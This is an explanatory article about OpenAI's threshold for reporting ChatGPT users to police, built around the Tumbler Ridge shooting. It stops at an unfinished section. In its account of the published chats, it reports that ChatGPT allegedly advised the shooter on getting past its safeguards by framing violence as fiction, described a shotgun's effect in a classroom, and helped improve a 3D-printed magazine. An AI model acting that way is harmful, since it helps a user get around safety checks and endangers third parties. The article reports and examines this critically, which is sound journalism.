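# OpenAI's "credible and imminent risk" threshold for referring ChatGPT users to police

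## The shooting, the banned account and OpenAI's statement

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them write to it about hurting other people. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot, has a threshold for reporting such users to the police on its own initiative. In 2025, that threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A public dispute over it began in February 2026, after 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of fewer than 3,000 people in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold.

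### The attack

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she had been a student, and killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13, according to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel. She then killed herself. Some reports, including JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), give the toll as nine because they count her as well as the eight victims.

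In the days after the attack, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 people injured. The latest figure, in The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), is 27. Two of the 27 had gunshot wounds.

These are the dates that matter for the threshold:

| Date | Event |
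|---|---|
| June 2025 | An automated system flags Van Rootselaar's account. OpenAI staff review it, and the company bans it without telling the police. |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting. OpenAI contacts the police afterwards. |
| 20 February 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI staff had raised alarms in June. OpenAI issues its statement. |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI writes to the Canadian government and discloses that Van Rootselaar had a second account. |
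| April 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologises to the town. Victims' families file the first lawsuits. |
| September 2026 | Survivors file 30 more suits, and the province of British Columbia sues as well. The magazine Mother Jones publishes what it says are parts of the chats. |
| October 2026 | US prosecutors charge an alleged co-conspirator. |
| 3 December 2026 | A federal judge in California orders the release of most of the chat logs. |

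### Flag, ban and referral

An automated system flags a conversation or an account so that a person will look at it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quoted a post on OpenAI's website that described the next step. Conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others go to a small team that knows the company's usage policies and has the authority to act on them, including by banning accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement."

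A ban closes an account for breaking OpenAI's usage policies. Only the company and the customer hear of it, and it does little to restrain the customer. Van Rootselaar, who was 17 when OpenAI closed her first account, went on to use a second one.

OpenAI has to make a further decision to send the police a referral, which is a report about a user that the police haven't asked for. Companies also hand over records in response to police requests or court orders, but officers who have never heard of an account have little reason to ask about it. OpenAI made no referral before the shooting. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, has confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force afterwards.

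### What OpenAI said in February 2026

The story came out on Friday 20 February, ten days after the attack, in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI sent reporters a statement, and newsrooms quoted different parts of it. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes OpenAI as saying it found the account through "automated tools and human investigations" that look for misuse of its models "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI said that it had banned the account in June 2025 and had considered referring the user to police, but had decided against it because the conversations did not meet its threshold, which it described to 1130 NewsRadio as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

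That phrase has three parts. A risk is credible if the user seems likely enough to intend and carry out the violence that a reader should take it seriously, rather than treat it as fiction, venting or a joke. It is imminent if the violence is about to happen, though in its statement OpenAI did not specify a number of hours or days or explain what would count as evidence of this. The harm must be serious, physical and directed at other people, so a threat to property or a danger only to the user would not qualify.

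OpenAI added that it had seen no credible or imminent planning, according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the company also defended having a high bar, arguing that too much enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for instance when police arrive unannounced.

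Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, gave a fuller account in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) repeated that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the usage policies and whether it warranted a referral. Based on what the company could see in June 2025, she wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

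O'Leary also disclosed two facts that were not in the statement. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI learned of only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting people who return after a ban. It then passed the account to the police. OpenAI had also made its referral criteria more flexible some months before the letter, and under the new criteria it would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

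### How far the evidence can be trusted

Nearly everything known about the events of June 2025 comes from people with a stake in how the story is told, and it became public through several channels.

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the account, had people review it, banned it, decided against a referral to police, and discovered the second account late. These are the firmest facts, since most of them are embarrassing and a company facing lawsuits has little reason to invent them. The RCMP has separately confirmed that OpenAI made contact after the attack. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes an April letter to the town in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert police to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient",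 as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's claim that the chats contained no credible and imminent planning is less certain, because it is the company's judgment of its own decision, and an outsider can check it only by reading the chats that the reviewers read.

Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. They said some of the employees saw a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. Dozens of later articles repeat these details, but they go back to the same report and add no support. Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI had later confirmed the sequence of events. OpenAI did confirm the outline, but in its statement and in O'Leary's letter it said only that it had considered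 a referral and rejected it. Neither mentions how many people took part or whether leaders overruled anyone. The Journal's account may well be right, and nothing OpenAI said in February contradicts it, but on those points it rests on anonymous sources.

The lawsuits make stronger claims. The law firm Edelson, which represents plaintiffs, has reposted a news report that counts seven suits in April and 30 more in September. The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI should have called the police when it shut the account down. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the September suits accuse executives of putting the company's image before safety. British Columbia's suit alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leadership, including Altman, overruled it. This has not been proved, but if it is, it will identify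 the decision-makers the Journal's sources left unnamed.

OpenAI is contesting the cases. When the first suits arrived in April, it said it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence and had strengthened its safeguards. In September it asked the court to send the litigation to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports the company's argument that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to testify, and that much of the evidence about causation is there too.

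The alleged co-conspirator's case has produced a separate set of court papers. Holliday (2026), in *‘I shot them’*, reported the arrest of James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state who goes by Melody. According to The Canadian Press' *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), her lawyers said she and Van Rootselaar exchanged almost 74,000 texts from 1 August 2025 to the day of the killings. The papers are relevant to what Van Rootselaar was planning and when, but they are weak evidence about OpenAI's decision because the texts were all sent outside ChatGPT and after the ban.

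The public has so far seen excerpts of the chats in two Mother Jones articles by the journalist Mark Follman. The September article included ChatGPT's vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advice on getting round the chatbot's safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. As The Canadian Press (2026) noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, that article did not describe its sources. The November article concerns weapon parts and cites several unnamed sources. Van Rootselaar had made an ammunition magazine on a 3D printer and marked it with the name "Jess". ChatGPT called it "super cute" in one exchange and later advised her on making it work better. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) places these conversations in the months before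 the attack.

According to The News International, the advice on avoiding safeguards came after OpenAI had banned the first account. The reviewers of June 2025 could not have read exchanges from that period, so those exchanges can't show whether the reviewers applied the threshold correctly. They still reflect badly on OpenAI because they bear on how its product behaved and why its systems missed a returning user. Judging the reviewers' decision requires the conversations on the first account up to the ban, and the best public description of those is still the Journal's phrase about gun violence over several days.

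On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the California cases, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed and ordered them to be released on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions and held back the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file those under seal. She found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because press coverage had already made many of the communications public. Her reasoning gives the Mother Jones excerpts some support, since it suggests that they match the logs, but she did not confirm any particular quotation. Her order also does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

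The chat logs will not show how OpenAI's staff reasoned about them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's chief coroner has also called an inquest, a public inquiry into the deaths, which will examine the role of artificial intelligence.

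## What the 2025 rule required, step by step and word by word

Until the courts or the inquest make internal documents public, OpenAI's public descriptions of its rule are the best evidence of what the rule required in June 2025. OpenAI published the earliest description about two months after its decision on Van Rootselaar's account, and the rest after the shooting, when it had that decision to defend. The descriptions also differ in wording, in some cases enough to change whom the company would report.

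### What the public knew in June 2025

OpenAI had told users in general terms that it watched for misuse. According to Gizmodo's autumn 2025 article *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company's privacy policy allowed it to use personal data, including prompts, to "prevent fraud, illegal activity, or misuse". OpenAI had also said that automated systems and human reviewers monitored activity. Gizmodo does not date these statements, so some may be from after June.

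In its report on the second half of 2024, OpenAI also gave the number of government requests for user data and pointed readers to its policy on answering them. Neither document covers OpenAI's referrals to police.

The earliest known public statement of the threshold is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post of 26 August. Most of the post concerns people in mental distress, and OpenAI wrote it after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Only two sentences, which CP24 quoted after the shooting, deal with violence against others. They describe the small review team and its test for a referral, an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

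Apostol (2025), in *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, treated the post as OpenAI's formal acknowledgement that it might pass chats to the police. Apostol also reported complaints that the post didn't explain how OpenAI trained its reviewers, how they decided to escalate a case, who could open a flagged conversation or how long the company kept it. Critics feared that people who knew about the monitoring would talk to ChatGPT less openly.

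The threshold seems to have been an internal rule when OpenAI applied it in June, so no outsider could have held the company to its wording. OpenAI described the process in the present tense in its August post and did not mention when it began. O'Leary's letter confirms that an automated system and then human reviewers dealt with the account in June, so part of the process was in place by then.

### From a flag to a referral

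The process began when software flagged a conversation. The only details of that software come from OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), which lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material). OpenAI may have used a different mix in 2025.

Software of this kind needs a setting for how suspicious a conversation must look before a person sees it. If OpenAI sets it too high, a dangerous conversation never reaches a reviewer, and no one applies the referral threshold. O'Leary promised in February 2026 that OpenAI would periodically reassess these settings for violent activity. The company had already admitted in the August post that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content. That remark was about blocking content, not flagging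 users, but similar tools can make similar mistakes. The software did flag Van Rootselaar's first account, so the decision on whether to refer it to police fell to people.

Reviewers decide whether to ban a user by comparing what the user typed with a written policy, but to decide whether to refer the user to police, they have to predict from the same text what a stranger will do offline. A reviewer can easily be certain that a chat breaks the rules and still have little idea whether its author will hurt anyone.

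In August 2025 OpenAI described its small review team as "trained on our usage policies", which prepares them to decide whether to ban a user. It did not mention training in threat assessment, the practice of judging from behaviour and circumstances whether a person is moving towards violence. According to OPB, one of the complaints filed in September 2026 describes the staff who urged a referral as "trained threat-assessment professionals". Both descriptions may be accurate, because the plaintiffs are referring to OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which may not be the team described in the August post.

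Reviewers also need time to read more than the flagged message, which is often too little to judge from. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A reviewer with a long queue has less chance to read back through weeks of chats. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time", which it had not said in August 2025.

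A reviewer who found nothing wrong could presumably close the case, although OpenAI did not mention dismissal until April 2026. If the user had broken the policies, the team could ban the account. Both O'Leary and the April post explained that OpenAI also tries to spot people who open new accounts after a ban. According to the April post, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

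In April 2026, OpenAI first described a stage between ordinary review and referral. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk "using structured criteria". The company did not list the criteria or say whether this stage existed in June 2025.

The rule did not require OpenAI to refer every case that met the threshold. In August 2025 the company wrote only that it "may refer" such a case to the police. After the shooting, it told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. OpenAI may have weighed these only once, when it chose a high threshold, or again in each case. If staff weighed them in each case, they could have decided not to refer a user who met every part of the threshold.

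The two sides in the lawsuits disagree about who made the final decisions on referrals. In a statement reported by OPB, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, define and apply the standards for referrals. The plaintiffs allege that Altman and Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, approve these decisions. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

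### Four wordings of the threshold

OpenAI has described its test in at least four ways, without explaining the changes.

| Date | Where | Wording | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Blog post by OpenAI | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer" |
| February 2026 | Spokeswoman, paraphrased by The Wall Street Journal | credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | reports if the criteria are met |
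| February 2026 | Letter by O’Leary | "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" | explains why it made no referral |
| April 2026 | Blog post by OpenAI | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify" |

The spokeswoman's version is well attested. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* puts it in quotation marks, but that article summarises the Journal's, so it isn't independent support. The statement that 1130 NewsRadio quoted is better evidence, and it has the same words with the two adjectives reversed.

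The wording changed from "threat" in August to "risk" in February. Because a threat can be something a person says, a reviewer could have read the August wording as requiring the user to declare that he would attack. The February wording is broader in that respect, since a risk can exist without any declaration.

It is also narrower, because it adds "credible". The word may have changed little in practice, since a reviewer can hardly judge a threat imminent without believing it. Still, making credibility an explicit requirement gives a reviewer who doubts a threat a reason to reject the case. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the word was in the internal rule in June 2025 or the company first used it when explaining the decision afterwards.

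O'Leary's word "planning" is narrower still. Planning means activity such as choosing a place or working out how to get a weapon, and a person can be dangerous without doing any of it in ChatGPT. If reviewers in June 2025 were looking for planning, they would have passed over a user whose chats showed rage and access to guns but no plan. O'Leary may have meant planning only as evidence of a risk, since elsewhere in the letter she wrote of "an imminent and credible risk". Her phrase is also odd because, read strictly, imminent planning has not started yet.

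The word "and" also makes a difference. AP reported that OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, which would mean that any planning it saw was neither. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified planning that was credible and imminent, which would also be true if staff had found the planning credible but had seen no sign that an attack was close.

In April 2026 OpenAI dropped the words "serious physical" from the rule. Taken literally, the new wording covers minor assaults and harm that is not physical. OpenAI probably did not intend this, because the surrounding passage is about violence and "potentially serious, real-world harm". The change from "may refer" to "we notify" looks more important, because it turned an option into something close to a commitment. In November, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, still gave the April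 post as the description of OpenAI's policy.

The stated condition for human review also changed. In August 2025, it covered users "planning to harm others". By February, in the Journal's paraphrase, it covered users who express an intent to harm, and in April reviewers were looking for signs that a user "may carry out an act of violence". Each version would cover more people than the one before, although OpenAI may have been describing the same practice in different words.

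### What a reviewer had to find

If the spokeswoman's wording was the rule in June 2025, a reviewer had to find all of its elements in the same case.

"Credible" covers both whether the user means the threat and whether they could carry it out. A user may briefly mean a threat but own no weapon, or own several rifles but be writing satire. A reviewer can look for signs of intent in the text, such as a user returning to the same idea for days or asking practical questions. Ability is harder to judge because the reviewer can read that a user has a gun but can't search the house or ring the school.

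OpenAI's wordings don't define "imminent," so a strict reviewer might want a date, while a more flexible one might accept preparation as a sign that the attack is close, such as a user writing that he has packed the car. Of all the elements, this one depends most on what the user discloses, because a person can get ChatGPT's help with a plan without mentioning when he means to carry it out.

The kind of harm is usually easier to judge. The word "others" does not require a named victim, so a danger to whoever is in a railway station would be enough.

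Reviewers also had to make a positive finding, because OpenAI's verb in August 2025 was "determine" and O'Leary's was "identify". If a user wrote nothing about timing, the reviewer had no evidence of imminence, and this counted against a referral whatever the user intended.

Meeting all the requirements at once is harder than meeting any one of them. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a user is serious about an attack and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that the user will act within days. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. If referral requires an attack within days to be more likely than not, the reviewer would not refer the user, despite believing that the user is probably serious.

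But the word in the rule is "risk", and an 18 per cent chance of a killing this week is a terrible risk. On this reading, the same reviewer should call the police at once. The decision depends on how sure the reviewer has to be, which none of OpenAI's four wordings specifies. The numbers here are invented, and real reviewers may not think in percentages, but they face the same choice between the two readings.

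### Four invented chats

Some made-up conversations show how a chat can meet one element of the threshold but not another. In each one, software has flagged the chat and a reviewer is applying the spokeswoman's wording.

Suppose a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a gunman walks through a shopping centre. The harm is serious and physical but fictional, so the risk is not credible and there is no reason to refer the novelist to police. There is probably no reason for a ban either, unless the novelist asks for workable instructions. But people also use fiction as a disguise, and ChatGPT itself suggested this in one of the exchanges that Mother Jones published. A careful reviewer would check whether the shopping centre is a real one near the writer's home, and whether the questions are about the gunman's character or his equipment.

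A man might write that he is going to stab his former manager, giving her full name and office address and saying he has bought the knife, but not saying when he will do it. Many people would find this chat the most frightening of the four, and it satisfies every requirement except imminence. A strict reviewer would ban the account without referring him to police. Another might treat the purchase as a sign that the attack is near and refer him. The wording permits both decisions, so the woman's safety would depend on which reviewer opened the file.

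Another user writes that he will kill people on Friday, three days away, but he names no place or victim. The date makes imminence easy to establish, but credibility is harder because anyone can make a vague threat and include a date. If the reviewer believes him, the case meets the threshold as OpenAI worded it.

Reviewers in 2025 may not have kept to the rule's wording in the Friday case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who do not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. That change would have had little point if reviewers had already been referring people who left out the target, so the company probably expected more detail in practice than the published wording required.

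Finally, a user spends several evenings describing attacks on crowds and mentions guns, but doesn't make clear whether he has any. The repetition suggests more than a passing mood, so a reviewer might well call the risk credible, but nothing in the chats indicates that an attack is close. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI probably bans his account but doesn't tell the police. If he carries on in the same way for another week, the evidence that he is serious gets stronger, but there is still no evidence that an attack is imminent. Of the invented chats, this one most resembles the public description of Van Rootselaar's first account.

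### The criteria meeting and two reported cases

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that OpenAI employees did a similar exercise in the summer of 2025, when they met and used about ten real cases to set criteria for referrals. This is a sensible way to make a vague rule usable, because people who can't agree on a definition of "imminent" may still agree on whether a particular chat should go to the police. But ten cases is not many for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a reviewer reading a chat that resembled none of them would have had only the rule's wording to go on.

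OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account in June, so a meeting "in the summer" could have come before or after that decision. If the meeting came later, the people who reviewed her account did not yet have the criteria it produced. Otherwise, her case was one of the early tests of those criteria.

The Journal also reported in May that OpenAI referred a student in Tennessee to the police but did not refer a teenager in Texas. The Tennessee case at least shows that OpenAI did make referrals, as a blog post had said it might. OpenAI has argued that police visits can distress young people, but that concern did not stop it from reporting the student. To judge whether OpenAI treated the two consistently, an outsider would need to compare what each of them wrote, and in particular check whether the Tennessee student's chats contained a sign of timing that the Texas teenager's lacked.

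### What does not count as a referral

OpenAI passes information about users to outside bodies in several other ways, and the published figures for these are easy to mistake for referrals.

People most often confuse these referrals with government requests, in which the police or another agency already has an interest in someone and asks OpenAI for data. With a subpoena, the agency can get what OpenAI calls non-content data, such as a name, an email address or payment details. To get content, meaning the text and files that went into or came out of ChatGPT, it needs something like a search warrant. OpenAI may also answer an emergency request if it believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent "an emergency involving death or serious physical injury".

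OpenAI published the figures for late 2024, OpenAI those for late 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the newest:

| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose roughly elevenfold, from 71 to 794. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The reports do not explain why it disclosed nothing in response to the other nine. The table omits US national-security demands because the law lets companies publish their number only in broad ranges.

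These numbers do not include referrals that OpenAI made to police on its own initiative. They would not have included a referral to the RCMP about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and they do not include the more than 200 referrals that OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026.

Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a separate channel with a different legal basis. US law requires online companies that know of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to the police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Reporting at this scale is possible because the material is itself evidence of a crime, and hash-matching can do much of the detection for known images. Staff do not have to decide whether somebody is about to act, which is the judgment that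 makes referrals for violence slow and uncertain. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, a post of November 2026, announced a new detection tool and support for investigators.

The threshold did not cover suicide or self-harm. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". ChatGPT was instead supposed to direct these users to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The privacy argument applies just as well to someone who confides a wish to hurt other people, so OpenAI evidently gave more weight to the danger to third parties. If a user wrote about shooting his classmates and then himself, only the danger to the classmates could justify a referral under the threshold.

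OpenAI later made an exception for minors. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, the company said it would try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who showed signs of distress, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. This exception did not yet exist in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the first account of Van Rootselaar, who was 17.

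## How the threshold was applied to the account in June 2025

OpenAI's staff disagreed about Van Rootselaar's first account when they reviewed it, and the parties to the lawsuits now dispute what the company knew. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold, while the plaintiffs say its investigators found a credible threat and executives overruled them. Both claims could be true, because the threshold required a threat to be imminent as well as credible.

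### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI has confirmed that an automated system flagged the account. In her letter, O'Leary gave the reason only as a violation of the usage policy. Brumfiel (2026), in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, described an April complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the shooting with catastrophic injuries. Her lawyers allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". By September, the plaintiffs were calling it "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

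Both phrases read like the name of a category in OpenAI's software. If so, the software attached the word "planning" to an account in which the company says it identified no credible and imminent planning. This is awkward for OpenAI but not contradictory, because a category that covers both "activity" and "planning" would include a user who had done only one of them.

Van Rootselaar had been writing about gun violence for several days, according to the people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Reviewers could therefore see that she kept returning to the subject, which is harder to dismiss than messages from one angry evening. But the Journal called what she described "scenarios", which people also write for games and stories. It did not report whether she presented hers as fiction, a fantasy or something she meant to do.

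Staff seem to have known which country she was in, since some of them wanted to alert the Canadian police, but they may have known little else about her. After the attack, the Journal reported that she had made a game simulating a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's reviewers looked for such material in June, or that all of it existed by then. Mother Jones pointed out in April that a technology company usually decides these cases knowing only what the user does on its platform. O'Leary's defence of the decision was similarly limited to "what we could see at that time".

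About a dozen employees then debated what to do. The Journal's sources did not say how many took each side, only that "some" employees read the chats as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to tell the police. The others may have argued against a referral, or they may just not have been convinced.

The plaintiffs describe a more united group. According to OPB, they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. Both accounts could be true if the dozen people at the meeting included some from outside that team, such as the lawyers. OpenAI has not published a list of who took part.

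OpenAI banned the account and did not tell anyone outside the company. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit "corporate risk" by pushing a troublesome customer towards another chatbot. A threat assessment leader in US law enforcement described a familiar pattern in which an organisation records a concern, discusses it, and then talks itself out of reporting it for fear of being wrong. Both have relevant experience, but the magazine did not report that either had seen the file, so their remarks are informed guesses about OpenAI's motive.

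A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations gave Mother Jones a more favorable account, saying that the company's safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. He added that the triggers for a referral can vary with a country's regulations. Differences between countries may have mattered in this case. O'Leary promised in February 2026 to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests that OpenAI had none in June 2025, though no source claims that this affected the decision.

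### Which of the published chats bear on the decision

Harrison Dupré (2026) observed in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the public knew almost nothing of what Van Rootselaar had typed until Mother Jones published its article on 24 September 2026. Mark Follman, who wrote the article, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed "significant portions" of her ChatGPT history and had spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. Readers therefore have one journalist's selection from an incomplete record. Mother Jones's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed in April. None of this is a reason to think the quotations are false, but it makes seeing the surrounding conversations more important.

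The two accounts have to be considered separately when assessing the June decision, because reviewers could read only what she had written by then. Much of the coverage did not distinguish between them.

| When | Account | Content | Could reviewers have read it in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the ban in June 2025 | First | Gun violence scenarios over several days (The Wall Street Journal); discussion of attacking a famous mall (The Canadian Press, citing Mother Jones) | Yes |
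| After the ban, exact dates not given | Second | An account of the ban; advice on getting round safeguards; a scenario of an attack on a college campus (Vennavally-Rao) | No |
| The months before the attack | Not stated, probably the second | Graphic violent fantasies; conversations about weapon parts (Joveski) | Probably not |
| 10 February 2026 | Second | Questions about when in the school day shootings happen, and about the timing of well-known ones (Vennavally-Rao) | No |
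| No date given | One or both | Long fantasies of mass killing; talk of becoming notorious; images of deadly violence and self-harm (Vennavally-Rao) | Unknown |

According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the first account because Van Rootselaar discussed an attack with a "famous real-world mall as the target". This is the only detail in the September article that clearly concerns that account. If it is accurate, reviewers knew that the chats named a real place as the target, so the lack of a target cannot be the reason OpenAI made no referral.

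There is some doubt about where the words about the mall come from. Vennavally-Rao reported that when Van Rootselaar logged on with the second account, she told ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the content. The words may come from that later conversation. If so, they would be ChatGPT's explanation, based on what she had just told it, and much weaker evidence than a line from the June chats or from OpenAI's file on the account. The logs due for release on 8 December should show where the words come from.

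The undated talk of notoriety cannot count against the reviewers until someone establishes when it was written. Follman mentioned it while describing the contents of both accounts together, and she could have written it on the second account during the roughly eight months between the ban and the attack. The date matters because researchers who study mass shootings treat a wish for fame as a warning sign, so such talk on the first account would make the June decision look much worse.

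### The elements one at a time

Nobody disputes that the chats concerned serious physical harm to other people. Van Rootselaar was writing about shooting, and OpenAI has never suggested that the only danger was to herself or to property. Even if some of the self-harm images turn out to date from before the ban, a danger to herself would not have removed the danger to others.

Whether the risk was credible is harder to judge. The several days of writing, the alarm of some of the staff and, if Mother Jones is right, the choice of a real place as the target all suggest that it was. OpenAI also now seems to regard what it saw in June as credible, since it would refer the account under its revised criteria and O'Leary still used the phrase "imminent and credible risk" for what merits a referral. But the company reached that view after the user had killed eight people, and nobody can now read the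 chats as the reviewers did, without knowing about the killings.

Gebala's lawyers also contend in the complaint that OpenAI's leaders acted with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", as reported in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Part of this claim is well supported. OpenAI has acknowledged that in late April 2025, weeks before the flag, it identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University. In January, a spokesperson had also commented on a man who consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle in Las Vegas. So by June, OpenAI could not have thought it far-fetched that a user might carry out an attack. But a few attackers among hundreds of millions of users are weak evidence about whether this particular user would become one.

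The case that the threat was credible is weakest on whether Van Rootselaar could have carried it out. No excerpt that clearly predates the ban shows her telling ChatGPT that she had a gun or could get one. Police had at one point removed guns from her home, but the reviewers had no obvious way to learn this. The release of the logs may not help much, because the judge has held back the conversations about weapons for now. A famous mall would also have been a long way from Tumbler Ridge. If reviewers knew where she lived, some might have taken the distance as a sign of fantasy, while others might have thought that she could travel.

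The evidence for a referral is weakest on imminence. Nothing published from before the ban includes a date, a journey or any preparation that would suggest an attack was close. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found a "credible" threat, and Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents them, summarises the finding as a "credible and specific" threat. Neither description of the finding includes the word "imminent". Brumfiel's article on the suit uses the phrase "the imminent danger" for what the company allegedly failed to report, but it does not attribute the word "imminent" to the safety team.

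The attack came about eight months later, at a school instead of a mall. As far as is known, anyone at OpenAI who predicted in June that no attack was imminent was right about the following days and weeks, though they may have been wrong about whether the user was dangerous. The timing suggests that someone applying the threshold strictly could have decided in good faith not to refer her to police.

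OpenAI has never said plainly whether the missing element was credibility, imminence or both. Imminence is more likely, because there is so little evidence of it and because OpenAI later stopped requiring details such as timing. But the company may also have doubted that she meant what she wrote. A looser test of imminence would have changed the result if leaders thought she was serious but saw no sign that she would act soon, though it might not have if they took the chats for fantasy.

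The dozen employees may have been divided in the same way. The Journal reported that some of them saw a sign of real violence, which sounds like a disagreement about whether she was serious. They could also have agreed that she was serious but disagreed about whether the rule allowed a referral. The staff who wanted to call the police may even have known the case fell short of the threshold and thought the company should make an exception.

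OpenAI has consistently said it made the June decision because the account did not meet the threshold. It has not cited the discretion that the word "may" gave it.

### Who made the decision

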